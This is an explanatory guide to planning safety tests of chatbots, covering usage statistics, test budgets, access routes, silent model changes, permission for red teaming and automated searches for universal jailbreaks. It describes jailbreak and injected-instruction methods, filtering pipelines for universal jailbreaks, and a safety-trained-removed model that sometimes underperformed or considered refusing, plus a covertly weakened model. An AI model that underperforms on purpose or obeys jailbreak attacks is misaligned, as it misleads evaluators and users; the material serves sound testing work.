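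OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also admitted that it had underestimated how many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Better usage data might have shown this earlier, but only if someone had used it to decide what to test.

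### Long conversations and people in distress

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may become less effective as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A test that stops after the first good answer can't detect this problem. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had let some harmful content through, usually because they underestimated how severe it was.

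Two months later OpenAI estimated how common such conversations were, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

One column counts users and the other counts messages. Someone who mentions suicide once in a week of recipe questions adds as much to the user figure as someone who mentions it every day, but adds only one message to the message figure. For suicide, the user figure also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs. The user figure better indicates how many people are at risk. Among 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. A tester deciding how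 many messages of each kind to send needs the message figure.

OpenAI warns that these rates are uncertain because the events are so rare. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and a classifier finds 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag about 1,090 messages, roughly eleven times the true number. A small change in the false-alarm rate would then change the estimate more than a large change in users' mental health would.

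OpenAI also used automated graders to assess responses in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It reported that 91% of the new GPT-5 model's responses were acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI chose test cases that models were likely to fail, so these results do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

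OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT can now draw on temporary *safety summaries*, short notes about serious concerns from earlier conversations. They are meant for cases where a person reveals an intention in one conversation and asks a harmless-looking question in another. OpenAI says that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others, but it gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean going from 40% safe responses to 60%, which leaves 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10% unsafe. The May 2026 update did not revise the estimates of how many users are in distress, so the October 2025 figures are still the ones to use for planning.

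A dispute over ChatGPT for Teens shows how an account's history can affect a test. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen accounts and held conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Alerts to parents often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough, and alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

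OpenAI's objection would explain some of the missing alerts but not make them harmless, because a real family would have the same unprotected hours after linking its accounts. Testers should record each account's age, when its protections became active and what earlier conversations it contains. They should also test both new and established accounts, which may behave differently because of safety summaries.

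### What misuse reports can establish

Creators also publish reports on deliberate misuse, which cover some of the people whom usage studies exclude. These reports usually describe accounts the creator has caught and banned. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when it detects users planning to harm others, a small team reviews their conversations and can ban their accounts. It also said it may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Such a case appears in a public report only if the creator detects it, judges it to be misuse and decides to publish it.

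A well-documented case can show that somebody tried a particular kind of misuse on a real system, and sometimes how they divided the work or disguised its purpose. That is a good reason to write a test for that misuse. If the case report includes the model's answers, it may also show which guardrail failed. But a ban alone doesn't show that the model gave useful help, since a creator can ban someone even if the model refused all their requests.

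Case reports can't show how common misuse is. If a creator reports 40 banned accounts this year and 20 last year, misuse may have doubled, or the creator may have got better at finding it. Readers also can't tell whether the 40 accounts were most of the offenders or one in a hundred. The cases are likely to overrepresent careless people and methods the creator already knows how to detect. A tester who copies only published cases will mostly test guardrails against attacks that somebody has already noticed.

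### From usage shares to 1,000 tests

Suppose a tester can run 1,000 tests on a general chatbot used much like ChatGPT. The simplest plan divides them by frequency, so a topic with 20% of messages gets 200 tests. The second plan multiplies each share by a severity weight, which is the tester's judgement of how much harm a bad answer could do compared with a bad answer to an everyday request:

*tests for a category = 1,000 × (share × severity) ÷ (sum of share × severity over all categories)*

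The topic shares below are for September 2026, and the rates of distress are OpenAI's from October 2025. Health has its own row because it accounts for more than 5% of messages and one in four users asks about it each week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*. For simplicity, the example subtracts that 5% from practical guidance and the distress messages from the last ordinary category. The severity weights are invented.

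| Kind of request | Share of messages | Tests by frequency | Severity weight | Tests by frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, except health | 23.1% | 231 | 1 | 111 |
| Health | 5.0% | 50 | 10 | 240 |
| Writing | 21.4% | 214 | 1 | 103 |
| Seeking information | 20.2% | 202 | 1 | 97 |
| Images and other media | 8.8% | 88 | 1 | 42 |
| Technical help | 4.6% | 46 | 1 | 22 |
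| Chat, personal topics and everything else | 16.81% | 168 | 1 | 81 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 240 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 48 |
| Emotional attachment | 0.03% | 0.3 | 100 | 14 |

For suicidal thoughts, 0.05 × 1,000 is 50. The products in all the rows add up to about 208, and 50 is 24% of that, so the category gets 240 tests. After rounding, two tests are left over.

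The frequency plan almost entirely misses people in distress. A random sample of 1,000 real messages would have a 61% chance of containing none that showed signs of suicidal thoughts. If the model mishandles 2% of such messages, a single test would have a 2% chance of revealing the problem, while 240 independent tests would have a chance of over 99%.

The weighted plan therefore includes fewer tests of everyday use. If one writing request in 200 goes wrong, reducing the number of writing tests from 214 to 103 lowers the chance of finding at least one failure from about 66% to about 40%. The plan also depends heavily on the weights. Lowering the weight for suicidal thoughts and psychosis from 1,000 to 100 reduces the number of tests on suicidal thoughts from 240 to about 32. Testers should therefore choose the weights before they see any results, preferably with clinicians and other people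 who understand the harm involved, and publish them with the plan.

Neither plan has a row for deliberate misuse, so both miss it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of its share of use, and a share of zero would give it zero tests, however severe the harm. Both plans also count messages, so 240 tests on suicidal thoughts could all be opening messages and never test the later part of a long conversation, where safeguards weaken. Neither plan would necessarily have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, because sycophancy can appear under any topic and testers find it only if they check answers for it.

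A workable compromise is to reserve part of the budget before using the formula. The tester might keep 150 tests for deliberate misuse, based on published cases and what experts fear, and 150 for long conversations, then divide the other 700 by frequency and severity. Suicidal thoughts would then get 168 tests and writing would get 72. Long conversations take more time than single messages, so the tester may have to run fewer of them or cut the total number of tests. The two allocations of 150 are judgements, like the severity weights, and the tester should revise them when new usage data or a new kind of failure appears.

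## Setting the scope, the access and the permission for a test

A tester whose plan reserves 150 tests for deliberate misuse still has to decide what counts as misuse, who is supposed to be attempting it, and when to give up. It is best to decide this before the first prompt, because afterwards it is easy to pick whichever definition suits the results. The tester also has to choose how to reach the system, record which system is answering, and get permission to attack it.

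### Turning a worry into a question

A test can show whether someone with no security training, using an ordinary paid account for ten hours, can get a chatbot to write ransomware, but no test can show whether the chatbot is safe in general. The ransomware question specifies a failure, a kind of user and an amount of effort, and changing any of them can change the result. For example, a chatbot that a specialist jailbreaks after 40 hours has failed a test of what specialists can do in a working week, but it may still pass a test of what a teenager can do in an evening, at least until someone posts the specialist's method online.

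Besides limiting hours, the tester should limit the number of messages and accounts, and decide whether to allow automated tools. A person typing by hand might make fifty attempts in an afternoon, while a program that rewrites prompts could make thousands.

The table gives a question and a pass criterion for six common types of failure. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Failure | Test question | The chatbot passes if |
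|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Can a user who keeps rewording a refused request get help with a prohibited task? | No response contains any item from a list of dangerous steps that experts drew up beforehand |
| Injected instructions | Does the chatbot obey an order hidden in a document that the user asks it to summarise? | It summarises the document without carrying out the order |
| Disclosure of private data | Will it give the home address of a volunteer who is not a public figure? | The response contains no correct private detail that the user didn't supply |
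| Reproduction of protected text | Will it continue a copyrighted novel from the opening line? | No run of more than 50 words matches the book |
| False statements | How does it answer a question that rests on a false assumption? | It corrects the assumption or admits that it doesn't know |
| Toxic content | Will it demean a nationality when a user asks for a joke about a neighbour? | The response contains no slur and no demeaning claim about the group |

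The pass criteria usually take more preparation than the questions. In the privacy test, the tester needs the volunteer's real address to check the chatbot's answer, because an address the chatbot made up would be a false statement, not a disclosure. In the test of injected instructions, the hidden instruction should ask for something harmless and easy to spot, such as an unusual word in the summary. The 50-word limit is arbitrary, but the tester should set it before the test, because a tester who has already found a 48-word match could choose a limit that lets the chatbot pass.

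The scope should also list the kinds of input to test. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases from four model families. For the GPT models, the success rate of attacks fell by 4% for text-only prompts but rose by 18% for prompts that combined text with other media, so someone who retested only with text would have reported an improvement.

### Choosing the access

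Testers can reach a hosted model in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Access | What the tester is testing | What a result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat page | The model with the creator's system prompt, classifiers and account features | What users of that page could get at the time |
| API with an ordinary account | The model and its classifiers, often without the chat page's system prompt | What programmers could get |
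| Special access with classifiers off | The trained model | How well safety training holds up alone |
| Special access to a version with its safety training removed | A model that seldom refuses | What the model is able to do |

A test without classifiers measures the model rather than the product. A tester who gets an attack program from Mythos 5 shouldn't report that Fable 5 supplies such programs to the public, even though the two have the same weights. Nor does a refusal on the public page show that the model doesn't know how to write one. Anthropic ran some of its own tests with classifiers and some without, and its system card notes which configuration it used.

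Anthropic had experts test whether its model could help with biological and chemical weapons, and gave them a version without safety training. Even this version considered refusing or performed below its ability on a small share of the tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions, but a low score from such a version can still understate the model's ability.

Testers like the API because software can send thousands of requests through it, but the results may not describe the chat page. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both through the API and on ChatGPT's page, where research assistants copied the messages by hand. OpenAI offers the API versions they used specifically so that people can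 evaluate how the chat models behave.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as on the chat page. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the chat page as through the API. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the chat page did worse. There were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Because the direction differed between the models, a tester can't correct API results by a fixed factor. If the question is about people using the chat page, at least part of the test has to take place there.

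Fable 5's system card contains a likely example of how such gaps arise. Anthropic found that the model responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of its Claude app. A programmer who sends requests without that prompt doesn't get the fix.

### Recording which system answered

For every session, a tester should record the exact version name, the date and time, the interface, the settings, the account type, the enabled tools (such as web search) and any notice that another model took over. The model's name alone is not enough. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again one model with two levels of safeguards.

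Settings can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why users of its coding tool complained in spring 2026 that Claude had got worse. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default *effort*, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some resumed sessions. On 16 April it added a system-prompt instruction to keep replies short, and one evaluation later showed that a line in the prompt lowered performance by 3%. None of this affected the API. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, partly because some staff were using a different build of the tool from the public.

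Requests can also go to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a fault in August 2025 initially sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different use. A later change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16%. In a test of 1,000 requests, about eight would have been misrouted at first and about 160 at the peak, and the tester could not have identified them from the model's name.

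Model creators deliberately move some version names to updated models. Kirgis and colleagues found that the same API endpoint (the address where an API offers a particular model) behaved in opposite ways two months apart. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI can direct the name Kirgis and colleagues used to an updated model without changing it. A tester should choose a name that includes a fixed date where the creator offers one.

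Even a dated model name may not guarantee the same behaviour over time. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024 to evaluate AI agents, and measured how strongly its evaluations influenced the agents' preferences. The effect was strong in May 2026 but exactly zero in all eight identical runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. That is possible, but OpenAI has not confirmed a change, and a fault in the test software could also explain the zeros.

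### Hidden limits in Fable 5

A tester can try to record a change of settings, but it is much harder to record a limit that the creator has deliberately hidden. At its launch, Fable 5 had a hidden limit that weakened its help with building frontier language models. Anthropic did disclose this limit in the 319-page system card that it published with the model on 9 June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by methods such as altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or using a small amount of extra training.

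Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample of 1,000 ordinary requests would have had about a one in four chance of containing an affected request. But a researcher testing how well Fable 5 could build training software might have had every answer weakened. She would probably have concluded that the model was worse at this work than it was.

The decision angered people with different views of AI safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the decision "secret sabotage", and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would keep the full model for its own research while holding others back.

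*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so the company needs time to make it robust. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms. Hiding a safeguard hinders attackers, who get no signal telling them which prompts to change, but it hinders honest testers just as much. Anthropic apologised for making the wrong trade-off and made the limit visible.

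The name "Fable 5" covers both arrangements, so a capability result from that week is hard to interpret without an exact date. Anthropic recorded the revision in the system card's changelog on 11 June. Testers should read a model's system card before they begin and check its changelog before they publish.

### Detecting a silent change from outside

Researchers can cheaply detect changes to a model that its creator doesn't announce. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. These endpoints return *log probabilities*, numbers that represent the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or piece of a word. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged only jumps far outside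 the usual variation.

They found 37 suspected changes. They asked four of the companies running the endpoints about some of these changes, and none confirmed one, though one company said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, so most of these results concern companies that host other people's models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change, although at the average rate they would have had about six. They included the GPT-4o version from the disputed 2026 experiment, which appeared stable from June to December 2025. It could still have been updated the following June, but its earlier stability is a reason to want better evidence of an update.

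*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through one large gateway return log probabilities. The method relies on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. At the lowest temperature, the model nearly always picks the most probable word, so most inputs produce the same first word every time. The researchers looked for short inputs for which two words are almost tied. The reply to such an input keeps switching between the two, and a tiny change to the model is often enough to break the tie.

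For each endpoint, they stored 50 replies to each of five such inputs, then collected three new replies to each input every day. Suppose an unchanged model picks between two words at random. It has a one in four chance of giving the same word three times in a row on one input. The chance that it does so on all five is:

*(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%*

Seeing this pattern for several days would therefore be strong evidence of a change. Over 23 days, the researchers detected lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. A host's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The host had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one.

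These methods have limits for safety testing. A creator could tighten a classifier for cyber requests without affecting the reply to the letter "x". People testing a chat page usually can't set the temperature or see log probabilities. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest hosts also alter their outputs through undocumented settings and default system prompts, so a detected change doesn't show that anyone has swapped the model.

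On any interface, a tester can check for updates to the system by repeating a fixed set of requests throughout the test. The requests should be close to the guardrails, some that the system should answer and some that it should refuse. Some answers will change even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises a 2024 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which a single version of a model gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. At the higher rate, 14 answers out of 200 would change. Running the set twice on the first day shows how much variation to expect.

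### Getting permission

Trying to get harmful answers usually breaks the creator's usage policy, even if the tester means well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that legal protections may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because creators often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Both authors test models, so they have a stake in this, but the exclusions are in the companies' published terms.

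The most immediate risk is losing the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes researchers who fear suspension and mentions that it has happened at many companies. Some also worry about their chances of getting a job at these companies. A suspension can also ruin the test, since the tester may lose the conversation history and the older account the test needed.

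The legal risk is harder to judge. The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under that law. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer says this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as looking for "a security flaw or vulnerability" while taking care to avoid harm. A test of whether a chatbot insults a nationality may not fit that description. The policy also covers only federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a company from suing or protect testers in other countries.

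A *safe harbour* is a company's promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules when they test its models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from some liability, and a technical one, which would stop the company from penalising their accounts. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue them may still close their accounts automatically. In return, they would have to protect privacy and prevent harm.

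Companies have been slow to adopt safe harbours. In 2023, leading AI companies promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but the Federation of American Scientists judged in 2024 that few had kept this promise, and asked Congress to create a safe harbour. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if a third party takes such action. Adoption is voluntary, so a tester has to check whether the model's creator has signed up.

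According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading creators with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026, mostly through bounty programmes with confidentiality terms. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led in risk assessment partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. But OpenAI selects its network of red-teamers through applications and decides what they work on, so the network is of little use to someone OpenAI hasn't chosen.

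Creators have reasons for these restrictions. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and to agree the timing of publication to protect its services and customers. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Even if Google is right, its argument is about how to handle reports and doesn't explain why careful testers should have to risk their accounts to produce them.

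Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty applies to the company that puts the model on the EU market, not to its users or independent testers. It doesn't give outsiders a right to test the model, so they still need the provider's permission.

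A tester's best protection is a letter from the model's creator that names the dates, topics and accounts and promises not to suspend the tester or take legal action. But if the creator knows every account, it can treat the test differently from ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises this problem for companies that host open models, since a dishonest host could recognise test queries and send them to a better model. One solution is for the letter to cover a few accounts that the tester identifies only after the test.

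A tester without a letter can still do useful work, such as checking for false statements, which rarely requires requests that a policy forbids. Tests that do require such requests are better left to an official programme.

### A test specification for an invented chatbot

Tolland is an invented company, and Wren is its general-purpose chatbot. An outside group wants to know whether people without security training can use Wren to write ransomware. The group's test specification fits on one page.

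| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Can an adult with no security training get Wren to write a usable part of a ransomware program within ten hours? |
| Not covered | The API, images, injected instructions, expert attackers, and how well Tolland detects and bans misuse |
| Effort | Twelve testers, each with one new paid account, ten hours and at most 500 messages; no software that writes or sends prompts |
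| Pass criterion | No tester gets any item on a list of dangerous components that two malware specialists wrote before the test |
| Access | Public chat page with all guardrails on |
| System | Wren 4.2, default effort, web search on, memory off, 2 to 13 November 2026 |
| Record of each message | Full text, time, account, version name, settings, tools used and any notice of fallback |
| Check for silent change | 200 fixed requests, half of which Wren should refuse; twice on the first day and once on each later working day. Pause and ask Tolland if at least ten more answers change than changed between the first two runs |
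| Permission | Tolland's letter covers the topic, the dates and all twelve accounts, and promises no legal action. Tolland learns which three accounts are unannounced only after the test, and restores any that it has suspended |
| When a dangerous component appears | The tester stops that conversation, doesn't ask for improvements, and tells the test leader at once. The specialists read the code but nobody runs it. The leader informs Tolland the same day |
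| Storage | An encrypted drive with no network connection, which only the leader and the two specialists can open. This includes screenshots. Testers don't use sharing links or paste the code into other AI tools |
| Publication and deletion | The public report describes the failure in general terms, without the prompts or code. The leader deletes the code once Tolland has confirmed a repair and the group has retested it, or after 90 days at the latest |
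| Hazards outside the scope | If Wren gives dangerous biological or chemical information, the tester stops immediately and makes no further copies. The leader reports it to Tolland through a secure channel |

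## Choosing testers and searching for failures

The specification for Wren calls for twelve testers with no security training because the test is meant to show what such people can do in ten hours. If Tolland wanted to know what a determined specialist could do, these testers would be the wrong choice, and the company could be falsely reassured if they found nothing.

### Four kinds of tester

Domain experts, such as virologists or malware analysts, know what a dangerous answer contains. Skilled red teamers know how to get past guardrails but may not be able to tell whether the instructions they obtain would work. Members of the public resemble the people who will use the model. Automated search uses software to write attacks and send them to the model.

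| Tester | Cost | Coverage | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | High per hour | Deep, but in one subject | Good for an attacker who knows the subject and is new to jailbreaks | Low; another expert would ask other things |
| Skilled red teamers | High per hour | Many ways of attacking, in fewer subjects | Good for a determined attacker | Low; much depends on a few people's experience |
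| Members of the public | Low per person, but somebody has to read the results | Many wordings, languages and concerns, with little depth | Good for ordinary users and casual misuse | Fair for overall rates, low for any single finding |
| Automated search | Low per attempt once the software exists | Thousands of variations on the ideas built into it | Good for attackers with similar software, poor for ordinary conversation | High for the attacks, lower for the model's answers |

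*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red teaming as slow, costly and sometimes inconsistent, and automation as faster and more thorough. It also warns that an attack success rate measured in one session may differ in the next.

Members of the public took part in large exercises early on. In 2022 Anthropic published nearly 39,000 attacks on its models by crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions asked the crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and relied on their judgement instead of giving examples. An exercise like this collects ideas that a small team would never think of, but a thousand people who spend an hour each can't replace one person who spends months learning how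 a particular guardrail reacts. The Wren test has the same limit because its 120 hours of testing are split among people who each work ten hours at most.

Combining different kinds of testers often makes sense. A red teamer can get the model to answer, a malware specialist can decide whether the code in the answer is dangerous, and software can then try the successful approach on a hundred other requests.

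### How automated search works

In a typical automated search, software proposes an attack by combining known techniques or having a language model write one. It sends the attack to the system being tested, and a judge, usually another language model, rates the response. The software then varies the attack, keeping changes that brought the response closer to the forbidden result, and tries again until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

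Some searches leave out the last step and send a fixed list of attacks, whatever the model answers. These *static* searches are cheap and make comparisons easier because every model gets the same attacks. *Dynamic* searches use the model's responses to choose later attacks, as a human attacker would. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) notes that dynamic methods cost much more but can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress.

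A dynamic search depends heavily on its judge. If the judge scores confident nonsense as real help, the software will get better at producing that nonsense. The search may also settle on the first approach that works, produce hundreds of versions of it, and miss other weaknesses.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, OpenAI ran an automated search for *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the search used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak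 initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that jailbreak's success rate fell to 0%.

An attacker who ran such a search on the public service would also risk losing their account. Testers with permission usually don't face this risk, so they should ask the model's creator whether and when its monitoring would have stopped them.

### How instructions change what testers find

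The same testers may find different failures if the organiser words their instructions differently. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, such as their length, how precisely they named the risk, and whether they defined harm. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They had a language model rewrite the instructions from each of five real exercises with human testers to cover physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy, each at three levels of precision. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most precise one called for directions for making a particular poison.

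This produced 45 sets of instructions. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with a published method. The researchers then sent the attacks to five models with public weights. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Precision of the risk | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, precise 17.3% |
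| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages for precision hide larger differences. Precise instructions worked best for psychological harm and worst for the other two kinds. Against one of the more heavily guarded models, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only physical harm, but 5.3% did when they named the poison. Part of this gap may arise because a broad instruction lets the attacker request something less closely guarded than a poison.

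The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the results for precision. The researchers assigned the levels of precision themselves, but whether a text had examples depended on which of the five original texts it was rewritten from. The difference between texts with and without examples may therefore come from something else in the originals.

Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the instructions and the model affected whether an attack succeeded. Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the model by a factor of 1.31. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as which model it tests. This may be true of the five models they used, but hosted models can differ far more, as FAR.AI's results below suggest. Together, the instructions, the kind of harm and the model accounted for only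 about a tenth of the variation in whether an attack succeeded.

All the attackers were language models. The main patterns held when a stronger commercial model was the attacker and when it was the target, but the researchers don't regard simulations as a substitute for studying human testers. Still, varying the instructions takes almost no effort. The group testing Wren could give half its testers a broad brief and the other half a list of specific components to try for. It should publish both briefs, because readers can't interpret a lack of findings without knowing what the testers were looking for.

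### FAR.AI's comparison of four hosted models

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard that compares how well hosted models resist the same attacks. Timm and colleagues broke down jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, into 67 building blocks, which fit together in more than 100 million ways. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red teamer built another 500, choosing blocks that tend to work. All the attacks were static, and the team sent them through the API.

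The attacks carried requests from five risk domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Trying every attack with every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team filtered the attacks separately for each model and domain.

1. Each attack was tried on eight requests and went forward if it succeeded on at least four.
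2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests. Those that succeeded on at least 54, or 75%, counted as universal jailbreaks for that domain.

The first stage took only 60,000 attempts per model and probably discarded few good attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight requests.

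| Model | Random attacks that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert-guided attacks that were universal (of 500) | Total | FAR.AI's headline cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

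Conditions differed slightly, but the differences don't explain the zeros. In the first stage, for example, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level and the other two models at a high level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium level should have made failures in Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol easier to find.

The red teamer wrote half as many attacks as the software, so expertise helped even more than the raw counts show. For Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The two sets tended to succeed in the same places, which is not surprising, since the red teamer used the same building blocks as the software and could not adjust an attack after seeing a response. The experiment measures how well an expert chooses from a list, and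 an expert free to improvise may find other weaknesses.

#### What the counts and costs mean

The totals of 448 for Grok and 249 for Gemini combine the random and expert-guided finds. They count attacks, many of which share most of their parts, so they don't show that Grok has 448 separate weaknesses or nearly twice as many as Gemini. The difference between finding hundreds of attacks and finding none is much more informative.

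The costs of $58 and $278 are averages: what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figure for Grok implies spending of about $3,650 for 63 finds. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and a model with ten unrelated weaknesses is easier to break into than one with ten versions of the same weakness. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated what it would cost to find and confirm a first universal jailbreak:

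*cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds*

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, and a tenth of them do well enough to get the full test of 103 requests, which includes the first eight. Each candidate takes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, so testing 50 candidates costs about $44. Giving every candidate the full test would cost about $258. The actual formula also raises the cost if the successful candidates are near-duplicates.

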